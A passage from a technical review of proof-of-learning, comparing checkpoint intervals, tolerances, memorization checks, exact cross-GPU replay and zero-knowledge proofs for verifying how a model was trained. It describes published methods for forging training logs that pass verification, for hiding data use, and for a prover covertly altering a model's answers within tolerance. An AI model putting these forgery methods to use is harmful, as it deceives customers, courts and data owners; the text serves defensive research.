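| 100 | about 810 | 13 TB | 2,900 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | about 81 | 1.3 TB | 29,000 | 36% |

Donaghy and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. At the run's usual speed of 28 seconds per step, replaying 29 of the segments between checkpoints would take about 23 hours on the 48 GPUs that trained the model. Saving the weights in 16 bits wouldn't shrink the checkpoints, because the weights are already in that format. The optimizer's averages make up 80% of each checkpoint's size.

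Write speed, like storage capacity, is an obstacle to k = 1. At the 365 MB per second that Xia and colleagues measured for writing checkpoints, saving 16.1 GB takes 44 seconds, longer than the 28-second training step. A cluster can write to many disks at once, but it would still have to save the full state at every step for four weeks.

The original selection rule, which replays the Q largest updates per epoch, doesn't suit this kind of training well. OPEN-1B saw no document twice, so its run was less than one epoch long. The rule would therefore replay Q segments in the entire run, and the verifier would have to choose that total directly.

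Larger models raise storage and replay costs by different amounts. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 32.14 billion weights that uses only 3.83 billion of them for each token. At 10 bytes per weight, a checkpoint would take 321 GB, and 810 of them would take 260 TB. The same team also trained a model that uses all of its 8.59 billion weights for every token. The larger model does less computation per token than the smaller one, but its checkpoints are almost four times the size. In the cost formula, storing one of its checkpoints therefore equals the cost of more training steps, so its cheapest interval is longer.

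## How much room does the tolerance leave for a false log?

A longer interval saves storage but requires a wider tolerance, δ. Once δ exceeds the distance the weights move in a segment, the comparison provides little evidence that the log is genuine. Suppose δ is 2.4 in ℓ2 distance, just enough to accept the worst honest 100-step replay of ResNet-20. In a late segment where the replay moves the weights by 1, the verifier would accept any logged checkpoint within 1.4 of the starting point, even one in the opposite direction from training.

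The replay reveals how far training moves the weights, so the verifier can spot such segments for free and should count them as unchecked.

### The dispute over cheap false logs

Anyone can get a genuine log by training, so in the original scheme Jia and colleagues counted a false log as a successful attack only if producing it took less computation than training. They assumed that the forger has stolen the finished weights and has the training data, but not the intermediate checkpoints or the batch order.

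"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" devotes much of its argument about false logs to those made by running training in reverse. No formula gives the weights before a known training step, so a computer has to search for them. Testing each candidate takes a gradient computation, about the work of one training step, so reversing a run should take at least as much computation as training. The paper states this as a conjecture, without proof.

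They also reversed 50 steps of each network and replayed the result at k = 1. For ResNet-20, the normalized ℓ2 error was 0.048, compared with 0.001 for an honest log. For ResNet-50, it was 0.016, compared with 0.002. A tight tolerance would reject both reversed logs. But the cosine distance rounded to zero for both the reversed and honest logs of ResNet-50, so a verifier who checked only direction might not have been able to tell them apart.

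The argument covers logs in which every segment is real training, but the verifier accepts any log whose errors stay below δ, even one that contains no real training. Zhang and colleagues exploited this gap later in 2021. At k = 100, they produced false logs for ResNet-20, ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 trained on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. These logs had smaller replay errors than honest ones and took less time to make.

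The false logs listed fewer steps than real training, and logs with more steps took more compute to produce. The table gives the range in which the less compute-intensive method both passed verification and used less compute than training. The last column assumes that compute is proportional to log length.

| Network | Steps in honest training | Steps in a successful false log | Cost of the shortest one, relative to training |
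|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 | 17% |
| ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,500 to 4,000 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500 to 18,000 | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can't stop the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps. That is reasonable for ResNet-18, where the false log could be almost as long as the honest one, but for ResNet-20, a false log of 78,000 steps would take about 13 times as much computation as training. A customer who orders 78,000 steps can insist on seeing all of them, but a court settling an ownership dispute can't, because a rival may claim to have trained in fewer steps. The attack also fails if the verifier already knows the training data, as the customer does.

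Fang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the attack depended on generous settings. They argued that the verifier should choose the checkpoint interval k, and that Zhang and colleagues had in effect let the forger choose it. When Fang and colleagues cut both the interval and the tolerance by a factor of ten, to k = 10 for ResNet-50, the attack stopped working.

That reply would be a good argument for short intervals if the same paper did not also introduce false logs that passed a fixed tolerance of 0.008 on both networks, even though the verifier replayed every segment. That tolerance is strict, at about a quarter of the honest 100-step error for ResNet-20 and a fortieth of the one for ResNet-50. The false logs' errors were far below it, so neither tightening it somewhat nor keeping it secret would have caught them.

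Fang and colleagues estimate that forging these logs takes at most a third of the computation of one training step per segment, however long the segment is. A shorter checkpoint interval k therefore means more work for the forger, but always less than training requires. The forger needs up to 33% of the computation of training at k = 1, 3% at k = 10 and 0.3% at k = 100.

In the same experiment, their version of Zhang and colleagues' false logs also passed at a tolerance of 0.008 on both networks. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Zhang and colleagues' attack fails for ResNet-50 under strict settings, though the two tests may have used different intervals. Either way, the evidence against fixed tolerances is stronger than the evidence that a short interval defeats that attack.

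Fang and colleagues also confirmed that a prover can fool a verifier who replays only the largest updates. In their test, the verifier replayed five updates per epoch, which were always valid, while the rest of the epoch was false. They calculate that producing such a log takes at most about 35% as much computation as training at k = 1.

Part of the original claim has not been refuted. Fang and colleagues also tried to produce logs that consisted of real training and ended at the stolen weights. They gave the forger full access to the training data and tried several approaches, including changes to the optimizer, but none reached the stolen weights with less computation than training. They could not prove that this is impossible. The false logs that did succeed with less computation all contained segments without real training, and they passed because of the tolerance or the selection rule.

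### Adding up the slack

Restarting each replay from a logged checkpoint keeps honest errors from building up, but it also means that nobody adds up the departures from real training that the tolerance permits. Each segment may depart by up to δ, so a log with T/k segments has a total slack of

total slack = (T/k) × δ

A fixed δ has to exceed the largest honest error, so the total tolerance across the log is at least the number of segments times that error. The table gives this minimum as a multiple of the reference distance. Jia and colleagues measured the ℓ2 errors for single steps and whole runs, and Zhang and colleagues measured those for 100 steps.

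| Network | k | Segments | Largest honest error | Smallest total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 1 | 78,000 | 0.001 | 78 |
| ResNet-20 | 100 | 780 | 0.033 | 26 |
| ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 78,000 | 0.002 | 156 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 780 | 0.333 | 260 |
| ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.82 |

A stolen model and a forger's own freshly trained one are about one reference distance apart. The total slack at k = 1 or k = 100 would cover that distance dozens or hundreds of times. To bring the total slack below one reference distance for ResNet-20 at k = 100, the verifier would need a tolerance under 0.0013, and would then reject honest segments with errors up to 26 times as large. The total is below one reference distance when the verifier replays the whole run as a single segment, but the tolerance for that segment is wide enough to admit a nearly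 unrelated model.

A shorter interval lowers the tolerance but increases the number of segments, so the effect on the total depends on how fast the error grows with the interval k. If the error grows as k^a, the total grows as k^(a − 1). The next table shows how ResNet-20's total of 26 at k = 100 changes as the interval shortens under three growth laws.

| Growth of the error | Total slack at k = 100 | At k = 10 | At k = 1 |
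|---|---|---|---|
| As √k | 26 | 82 | 260 |
| As k | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| As k^1.5 | 26 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

If error grows more slowly than the checkpoint interval k, shorter intervals give the forger more total slack. They reduce that slack only if error grows faster than k, as it does when training strongly amplifies small differences.

ResNet-20's total error is three times as large at k = 1 as at k = 100, because its error per interval rises only 33-fold over that hundredfold increase in k. ResNet-50's error per interval rises about 170-fold, so its total is smaller at k = 1. The single-step errors are rough, and rounding alone would allow a total at k = 1 between 39 and 117 for ResNet-20 and between 117 and 195 for ResNet-50. Those ranges don't change which interval has the larger total, but other measurement errors could.

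These totals assume one fixed tolerance for the entire run. A tolerance that follows the honest error from stage to stage would leave less slack. If honest errors averaged a tenth of the largest, ResNet-20's total at k = 1 would fall from 78 to 7.8, which still leaves plenty of room for a false log.

If honest errors were much smaller, like the 32-bit errors in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, they would total only about a thousandth of ResNet-20's reference distance over 78,000 steps, far too little to reach a stolen model. With the paper's largest error for 16-bit training, about 6 × 10⁻⁴, the total would be 0.65 reference distances, which is uncomfortably close to enough. These figures are only indications because the networks differ, but they suggest that a verifier gains more by finding and removing avoidable error than by shortening the interval.

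### Relative tolerances and random draws

A relative tolerance limits the error to a fraction of the segment displacement, so a segment cannot pass just because the logged and reproduced movements are both tiny. This stopped the false logs known when Fang and colleagues tested the tolerance.

A relative tolerance doesn't bring the total slack below 1 by itself. Suppose each 100-step segment moves the weights by 5% of the reference distance and the verifier allows an error of a tenth of that movement. The slack is then 0.005 per segment and 3.9 over 780 segments. But every logged checkpoint now has to lie near where real training would lead, and to find that point a prover has to do something close to the training. Relative tolerances therefore restore much of the original argument about how much computation a false log takes, although nobody has proved that they restore all of it.

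Verification is less reassuring against a prover who does most of the training but wants to manipulate the result. Su and colleagues tested such a prover in outsourced fine-tuning. The prover knows the verifier's rule, keeps every deviation within the tolerance and tries to change the model's answers to selected inputs. Benchmark scores stay nearly the same, so the customer wouldn't notice the change from ordinary testing.

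Some of these attacks passed the original scheme's weight-distance check even at an interval of one step. Su and colleagues' check compares gradients instead, and none of the attacks passed it in any setting they tested, with intervals of up to 2,000 steps. They argue that clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights, so it is easier to see in the gradients. These results are strong evidence that the quantity the verifier compares can matter more than the interval. Su and colleagues leave attacks on the optimizer's stored averages out of scope.

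The verifier can address the weakness in replaying only the largest updates by drawing updates at random, but only after the prover has committed to the log. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

Their results also show why some replay is necessary. A fabricated run can copy its gradient statistics from genuine training, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell these runs from honest ones.

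However, random selection does not help when the tolerance is loose. The verifier in that test replayed everything, so the false logs that passed at 0.008 would have passed under any selection rule.

Fang and colleagues point out that the data signatures in the log add to the forger's work, because the forger has to prepare data for the entire log instead of only for the segments the verifier samples.

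### Looking for traces of the training data

Choi and colleagues use a check that needs no tolerance on weights. Their aim is also more demanding than that of proof-of-learning, because they want to establish which data produced a model even when a cheater is willing to use more computation than honest training would take.

The check relies on a short-lived kind of memorization. Just after a language model trains on a piece of text, its loss on that text is unusually low compared with its loss on similar text it hasn't seen. The gap then fades as training continues. For a training example d and weights W, they define

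memorization = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the held-out average is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, the memorization is 0.3. In an honest log, memorization should jump between the checkpoints before and after the segment that contains d. A made-up checkpoint that wasn't trained on that data should show no such jump, however close it is to its neighboring checkpoints.

The same measurement gives a limit on how much of a segment the prover skipped:

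1. Compute the jump for a sample of held-out examples, and find the value that the lowest tenth of them fall below.
2. Compute the jump for a sample of the examples that the prover says were in the segment, and count how many fall below that value.
3. Divide the second share by the first.

Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall below the threshold. If 2% of the claimed examples fall below it, the prover skipped at most about 20% of the segment.

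Choi and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million. The effect remained when GPT-2 trained on the same text twice, but it would probably be weaker in the ResNet runs, which trained on the same images 200 times. Choi and colleagues' checks add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original training run, so a verifier can apply them to every segment and replay only the suspicious ones.

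They also prevent the prover from choosing the initial weights and the order of the data. A random seed computed from the dataset sets both, so changing the data changes them too. This makes it much harder for the prover to arrange a run that ends at weights it already has.

Choi and colleagues report that their methods together caught every attack then published against proof-of-learning, but they don't claim provable security. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model that memorized the declared data may also have trained on other data, so the memorization check is poor at detecting added data. Su and colleagues' adaptive attack also got past the check in at least one setting. The check is a useful addition to replay, especially for detecting skipped training, but it can't replace replay.

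### Logs that list different training data

A log can also be false even if all its checkpoints are genuine, because it can misstate the training data. This matters when someone asks a company to delete their data, or when a copyright owner suspects that a model used their work. The company could produce a log that keeps the checkpoints from the original run but omits the disputed example from every batch. If that log passed verification, the company would appear to have proof that it never used the example.

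A log within tolerance doesn't uniquely identify the training data, because a training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* introduced this problem in 2021.

Membership inference tests estimate whether a model was trained on a given example. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) produced logs that omitted a chosen example but still passed their tolerance. This worked for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. It didn't work for outliers, which have no close substitutes in the data. This gives some protection to people whose data are unusual, who may have the most to lose.

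Whether these logs would fool a careful verifier depends on the tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* compares the errors from substituted data with those from honest single-step replays, and finds a large gap in most cases:

| What the prover replaces | Arithmetic | Error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| Every example in the batch | 32-bit or FP16 | at least 10,000 times as large |
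| Every example in the batch | BF16 | about 100 times as large |
| One example in 100 | BF16 | about the same, or 10 times as large |

Replacing one example has less effect because the other 99 stay the same. Swapping one low-loss example for another also changes little, because both contribute small gradients. This helps the prover late in training, when losses are low. But the example appears once in every epoch, so in a 200-epoch run the prover has to replace it 200 times, including early on, when its gradient is large. For the log to pass, the tolerance has to be large enough to cover the substitution that causes the largest error.

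The gap shrinks if the verifier isn't sure what hardware the prover used. In the same paper's example, an honest log from a different GPU model could have 100 times the error that the verifier measures on one machine. A tolerance wide enough to accept that log reduces the gap in the table's first row from four orders of magnitude to two.

A long checkpoint interval probably makes a substituted example even harder to detect. The measurements above are for k = 1. At k = 100, an example that appears once per epoch affects at most one step of a segment, while the tolerance must cover the noise of all 100. ResNet-20's honest error was 33 times as large at that interval. A substitution that produced ten times the honest single-step error would fail at k = 1 but could pass at k = 100, unless the later steps amplified it. A short interval is therefore better for checking which data was used, because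 the prover doesn't alter the checkpoints and so can't exploit slack that adds up across segments.

Zero tolerance would leave almost no room for a false log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) calls a substitution exact if it reproduces the gradient with no error and approximate if it leaves a small one. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Baluta and colleagues proved that existing methods can't produce exact substitutions. For fully connected networks, the paper finds that infinitely many batches may give the same gradient if the inputs can be any real numbers. But a substitute batch must consist of valid images, with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 and a single correct label each. The paper conjectures that finding such a batch is computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but doesn't prove it.

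In theory, for any positive tolerance, the probability that a close enough substitute exists approaches 1 as the prover increases the batch size. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyzes how likely a random replacement is to fall within a given tolerance. It treats replacing a whole batch as equivalent to replacing a single example repeated throughout the batch.

Liu and Sharma's system is built to check both claims that a given text was in the training data and claims that it was absent. The trainer records a commitment to the weights, the optimizer's state and the data at every update, and a random sample of updates must replay exactly. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On a model with 2.02 billion, it made training at most 19% slower and increased memory use by at most 11%. The practical version requires that the trainer cannot tamper with the protected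 program that writes the record, and the chance of detecting false updates still depends on how many there are.

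## Can the error be removed instead of tolerated?

A verifier needs no tolerance if the replay matches the log bit for bit. Since 2024, several teams have achieved this across different types of GPU, with models of up to 8 billion weights. It usually slows training, by an amount that depends mainly on which machines have to give the same result.

### What changes when a replay is exact

With exact replay, an honest log has zero reproduction error at every checkpoint interval k, so the tolerance δ can be zero. An honest log then passes however many segments the verifier replays, and a false log cannot accumulate permitted errors across segments. Replaying ResNet-20's whole run as one segment requires a tolerance close to the distance between unrelated models under ordinary drift, but with exact replay it is the strictest check available, because matching final weights show that the declared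 training leads to exactly those weights.

The verifier can also compare the hash of the replayed weights with the published hash, instead of the weights themselves. The checkpoint interval still determines how much the prover stores and how many steps the verifier replays, and random sampling is no more likely than before to select a single altered segment.

Two parties who disagree about a run can use the hashes to find where their results part. Srivastava and colleagues adapt a procedure from blockchain research:

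1. The prover and the verifier each carry out the full training and hash the weights every k steps.
2. Each arranges the hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree, in which every higher node is the hash of the nodes below it. The hash at the top, the root, changes if any leaf changes.
3. They compare roots. If these match, the two runs had the same weights at every checkpoint.
4. If the roots differ, they compare the left-hand nodes one level down. They follow the left branch if those nodes differ and the right branch if they match, and do the same at each level below.
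5. This leads to the first checkpoint at which the runs differ. A judge loads the checkpoint before it, on which both sides agree, replays k steps and sees whose hash comes out.

Searching 780 checkpoints takes about ten comparisons, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At k = 1, the same run would have 78,000 checkpoints and need 17 comparisons, and the judge would replay one step instead of 100. With inexact replay, the search would be useless, because rounding alone would make the hashes differ at the first checkpoint after the start, and every search would end there.

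The judge does little work, but the verifier has to repeat the entire training to have anything to compare. *Verde* (2025) describes a system for refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to several provers and a referee settles any disagreement. Such schemes work as long as one participant is honest, and Srivastava and colleagues assume the same of their verifiers.

With zero tolerance, innocent faults also count as mismatches. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that hardware glitches can silently corrupt a large training run. They use bitwise alignment to debug language-model training in production, because loss curves are too noisy to show where a run went wrong. An honest prover whose GPU flipped one bit would fail an exact check, but the search would at least lead both sides to the segment where the flip happened. Donaghy and colleagues used their hashes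 similarly when engineering problems split the training of OPEN-1B into seven stretches. After each restart, they confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add numbers in its own order, and they remove the resulting differences by rounding. If the client wants a 32-bit model, for example, the prover trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits, in both the forward and the backward pass. A different order of addition changes only the last digits of a 64-bit number, so two GPUs almost always get the same 32-bit value after rounding.

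The exceptions are values close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the prover's GPU computes 2.4999 and the verifier's computes 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, which turns a difference of 0.0002 into a difference of 1. Srivastava and colleagues found that runs with rounding alone still diverged.

The prover therefore records a rounding direction for each value. For 2.4999, it records "down". The verifier computes 2.5001, which would normally round up to 3, but it follows the record and rounds down to 2.

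If the verifier copied the prover's rounding direction every time, it would cause new errors. Suppose the prover has 2.0001 and the verifier has 1.9999. The prover rounds down to 2 and the verifier rounds up to 2, but a verifier who copied "down" would get 1. So the prover records "ignore" unless the value is further than a threshold τ from its rounded value. In units of the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers, τ lies between 0.25 and 0.5, where 0.5 is the rounding boundary.

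The best threshold τ depends on how much the GPUs' results differ for a given operation. It was 0.305 for convolutions and 0.499 for normalization layers. If values are spread evenly between neighboring 32-bit numbers, the prover has to record a direction for a fraction 1 − 2τ of them, which is 39% for convolutions and 0.2% for normalization layers.

Random numbers needed separate treatment. Given the same seed, PyTorch's generator produced the same random integers on five GPU types when drawing up to 40,960 numbers at a time, but at 40,961 one older GPU produced different output. Srivastava and colleagues avoided this by drawing smaller blocks and joining them.

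In tests of the method, the verifier's weights matched the prover's exactly for every pairing of an NVIDIA A40, a Titan Xp and an RTX 2080 Ti. The tests covered ResNet-50 (23 million weights), trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 (117 million weights), fine-tuned on Shakespeare.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the prover | 28 s | 11 s |
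| Time for the verifier | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the verifier | about 25 | about 21 |

The slowdown relative to ordinary training could be many times larger than the table's figures of 1.2 to 1.4 times for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the verifier. The baseline for those figures probably already includes 64-bit arithmetic, which these GPUs perform at about a thirtieth of their 32-bit speed or less. Otherwise, a step on 64 small images would hardly take 24 seconds. Srivastava and colleagues list the slowness of higher precision as a limitation.

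The storage saving also depends on the checkpoint interval used for comparison. GPT-2's log is over 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB per step that Srivastava and colleagues calculate for the original proof-of-learning scheme, but that figure assumes a checkpoint after every step. At k = 100, the original scheme would need 28 MB per step, only slightly more than the rounding log. For ResNet-50, the log saves no storage even at k = 1, because the model's weights take 92 MB in 32-bit numbers, no more than its log for one step. Its rounding log would take around 7.5 TB for a run of 100 epochs, or about 78,000 steps.

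For ResNet-50, the log has about 456 million entries per step. The verifier needs only around 25 of them, but nobody can yet predict which. With coarser rounding, it needs fewer. When Srivastava and colleagues dropped the last six bits of each 32-bit number, the verifier needed no corrections in the steps they measured, and the test loss barely changed. Doing without the log would still be risky, because one missed correction anywhere in the run would make the hashes differ.

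For comparison, Srivastava and colleagues measured how far apart models end up without the method. Over ten pairs, the average ℓ2 distance between the weights was 1.1 when only the GPU differed and 133 when the data order differed. The ratio is 0.8%, far below the 95.5% for Jia and colleagues' whole-run replay of ResNet-20. Deterministic operations and a fixed seed may account for part of the gap, but the two ratios can't be compared directly because Srivastava and colleagues don't report the network or the length of the runs for these distances.

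The rounding log gives a dishonest prover some freedom even though δ is zero. A prover who knows the verifier's GPU can choose the rounding direction wherever the two machines' values fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and then pick among the resulting models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings. But their correction rule compares only directions, so if the prover falsely recorded "up" for a value of 2.3, the verifier would change its result from 2 to 3. The verifier should refuse any correction to a value that isn't very close to a boundary.

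### Simulating the prover's GPU

Hawkeye, a system by Badash and colleagues, runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the arithmetic in modern training. The prover only has to report the type of GPU it used.

The details of these circuits are only partly public, so Badash and colleagues inferred them by feeding in chosen numbers. To find the order of addition, they mixed very small values with a group of very large ones that sum to zero. If the circuit adds the large group first, the group cancels and the small values remain in the result. Otherwise, small values are lost to rounding when they are added to large ones, and the result changes.

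On Ampere GPUs, the circuit adds the running total to the first eight products, then adds the other eight. On the newer Hopper GPUs, it adds all 16 products to the running total at once and keeps 25 significant bits instead of 24. Both cut off extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

This reconstruction conflicts with the paper's example, in which an A100, an Ampere GPU, returns 0.0020 for a sum of four products. Alongside a value of 65,504, the smallest increment that 24 bits can represent is about 0.004. If all four products are among the first eight, the circuit should therefore drop both values of 0.001 and return 0, as the L40S does. The example may come from a different kernel.

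In tests, the simulator matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and on matrices of 4,096 × 4,096. The tests covered the Ampere, Hopper and Ada Lovelace generations and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model, which would also require knowing how convolution and attention are implemented.

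Hawkeye adds no overhead to training, but simulation is slow. A processor that simulated a billion multiply-and-add operations a second would take 69 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and over half a year to simulate one training step of OPEN-1B. Badash and colleagues consider a slow check acceptable because the verifier needs to do it only once. They also suggest moving the simulation to GPUs, which looks essential for a large model.

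### Operators that give the same result everywhere

Exact reproduction adds the least overhead when the verifier uses the same type of GPU as the prover and divides the work among GPUs in the same way. In 2021, PyTorch's deterministic setting slowed training greatly and still left a large error. Newer tools do much better. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported overhead of 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large language models, but this figure covers only repeated runs of one configuration.

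To remove the error across different hardware, the *Verde* system uses RepOps, a library that reimplements common machine-learning operations with a fixed order of arithmetic. Donaghy and colleagues, who used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, had to standardize other details besides the order. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two, so RepOps always uses two. Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, so RepOps makes every other device do the same.

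They also had to make the 48 GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed order. On replay, a single device computes each GPU's share of a step in turn and adds the shares in that same order. If it ran as fast as each GPU did in training, one H100 would need about 18 minutes per step. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so a verifier with one H100 could replay a full segment in about 29 hours. Replaying the whole run would take nearly three years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the steps among many volunteers.

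The training itself was 5.2 times slower than an optimized PyTorch version on the full cluster, or 6.7 times slower with a hash after every step. The slowdown would have been greater without 8-bit arithmetic. On one machine with eight GPUs, the reproducible 16-bit version was 12 times slower than PyTorch. The 8-bit version was faster, but by the end of training its loss had drifted about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch run.

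Rhyner and colleagues avoid much of this overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant. They train in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 values share a power-of-two scale. All the products in a sum are then whole-number multiples of one small unit. As long as the absolute values of the products total less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum fits in a 32-bit floating-point number without rounding, so any order gives the same answer.

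Adding up the absolute products for every sum would take a lot of computation, so the system uses upper limits that are easier to compute. For example, the rows (3, −1, 2) and (4, 2, −6) have products 12, −2 and −12, whose absolute values total 26. Multiplying the sum of the absolute values in one row by the largest absolute value in the other gives a limit of 6 × 6 = 36. Taking the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares gives a tighter limit, √(14 × 56) = 28. Both limits need only a few statistics per row, which the system can reuse for many sums. If no limit is low enough, the system recomputes the result exactly.

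On ordinary web text, at least 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results passed the 24-bit condition. Even so, the system sends attention and most weight-gradient calculations straight to slower exact methods.

Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200. With the exact version, the losses and weights matched bit for bit at every step, on one GPU and on four. With each vendor's ordinary MXFP4 operations, the losses differed between the two starting at the first step, by a median of about 1% and by as much as 20%. The exact version also gave identical results on the AMD hardware when they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work during a run.

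In speed tests on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, exact training took 12% to 61% longer per step than ordinary MXFP4 at the larger input sizes, but was still no slower than training in 16-bit BF16. This slowdown is much smaller than OPEN-1B's, though the method depends on the 4-bit format and was tested for only 200 steps, compared with OPEN-1B's 80,957.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

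A cryptographic proof could let the verifier check the training without replaying any of it. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover shows that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the private data it used. Checking the proof takes far less work than redoing the computation.

Existing proof systems have no rounding differences because they use exact arithmetic on a finite set of whole numbers. But GPUs train with floating-point numbers, so someone first has to convert the model to fixed-point form. The proof then covers a different computation from the one the GPU performed.

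Such proofs are also slow to generate. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 78,000 steps would take over three years. Their own rounding method needed six seconds per step for a similar network. A later system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights.

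In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a design for the largest models with a single-digit percentage of overhead during training. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. The saving comes from proving only the parts that a verifier challenges:

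1. Before training, the prover publishes hashes of the data, the initial weights and a private description of the architecture.
2. During training, the prover publishes hashes of six intermediate results per layer at every step. A device on the network independently hashes the traffic between machines, so the prover can't invent a computation that never took place.
3. When the verifier challenges a step, the prover runs it again and supplies the intermediate values to a proof program.
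4. The program proves that these values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the operations is correct.

The prover still replays training in this design, and the replay has to be exact or the hashes won't match. Determinism is expected to add the most overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put it at 1.6% to 8.2%, based on tests of a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100 GPUs. They estimate a total overhead, including hashing, of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion weights. That estimate excludes generating the proofs and assumes the model is divided among GPUs in a way that is easy to make deterministic. For tensor parallelism, another common way to divide a model, the available deterministic settings reduce communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

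No one has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 open problems. The design covers neither reinforcement learning nor mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Storing the weights from the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-weight model takes 81 TB, and a challenge to an earlier step would require either keeping the weights from every step or replaying from an older checkpoint.

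### Comparing the routes

| Route | Cost to the prover | Cost to the verifier | Hardware covered | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 1.6–8.2% more time | Replay on matching GPUs | H100 | 7 billion weights |
| Rounding log, Srivastava and colleagues | 1.2–1.4 times the time, probably on top of 64-bit arithmetic; 20–96 MB per step | 1.3–1.7 times the time | Three NVIDIA types | 117 million |
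| Simulated GPU, Badash and colleagues | None | Slow simulation | Three NVIDIA generations | Matrix multiplications only |
| Fixed-order operators, Donaghy and colleagues | 5.2–6.8 times the time, before hashing | Replay with the same slow operators | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 1.6 billion |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | 12–61% more time at larger input sizes | Replay with the same overhead | AMD MI350X, NVIDIA GB200 | 8 billion for exact matches, 14 billion for speed |
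| Existing zero-knowledge proofs | Minutes per step | Checking a proof | Fixed-point arithmetic only | 13 billion, LoRA fine-tuning |
| Proposed zero-knowledge design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 2–10% estimated, plus proofs | Checking proofs of sampled steps | GPU clusters with network monitoring | None |

Matching hardware is the best choice for a customer who can specify the GPUs and software in advance and rent the same ones for the check. It suits an ownership dispute years later less well, because the original GPUs may be hard to find. In that case the prover needs a method that works on different hardware and has to adopt it before training starts. Only simulation could make exact checks possible for ordinary logs that already exist, but it still has to be extended from matrix multiplication to a complete training step.
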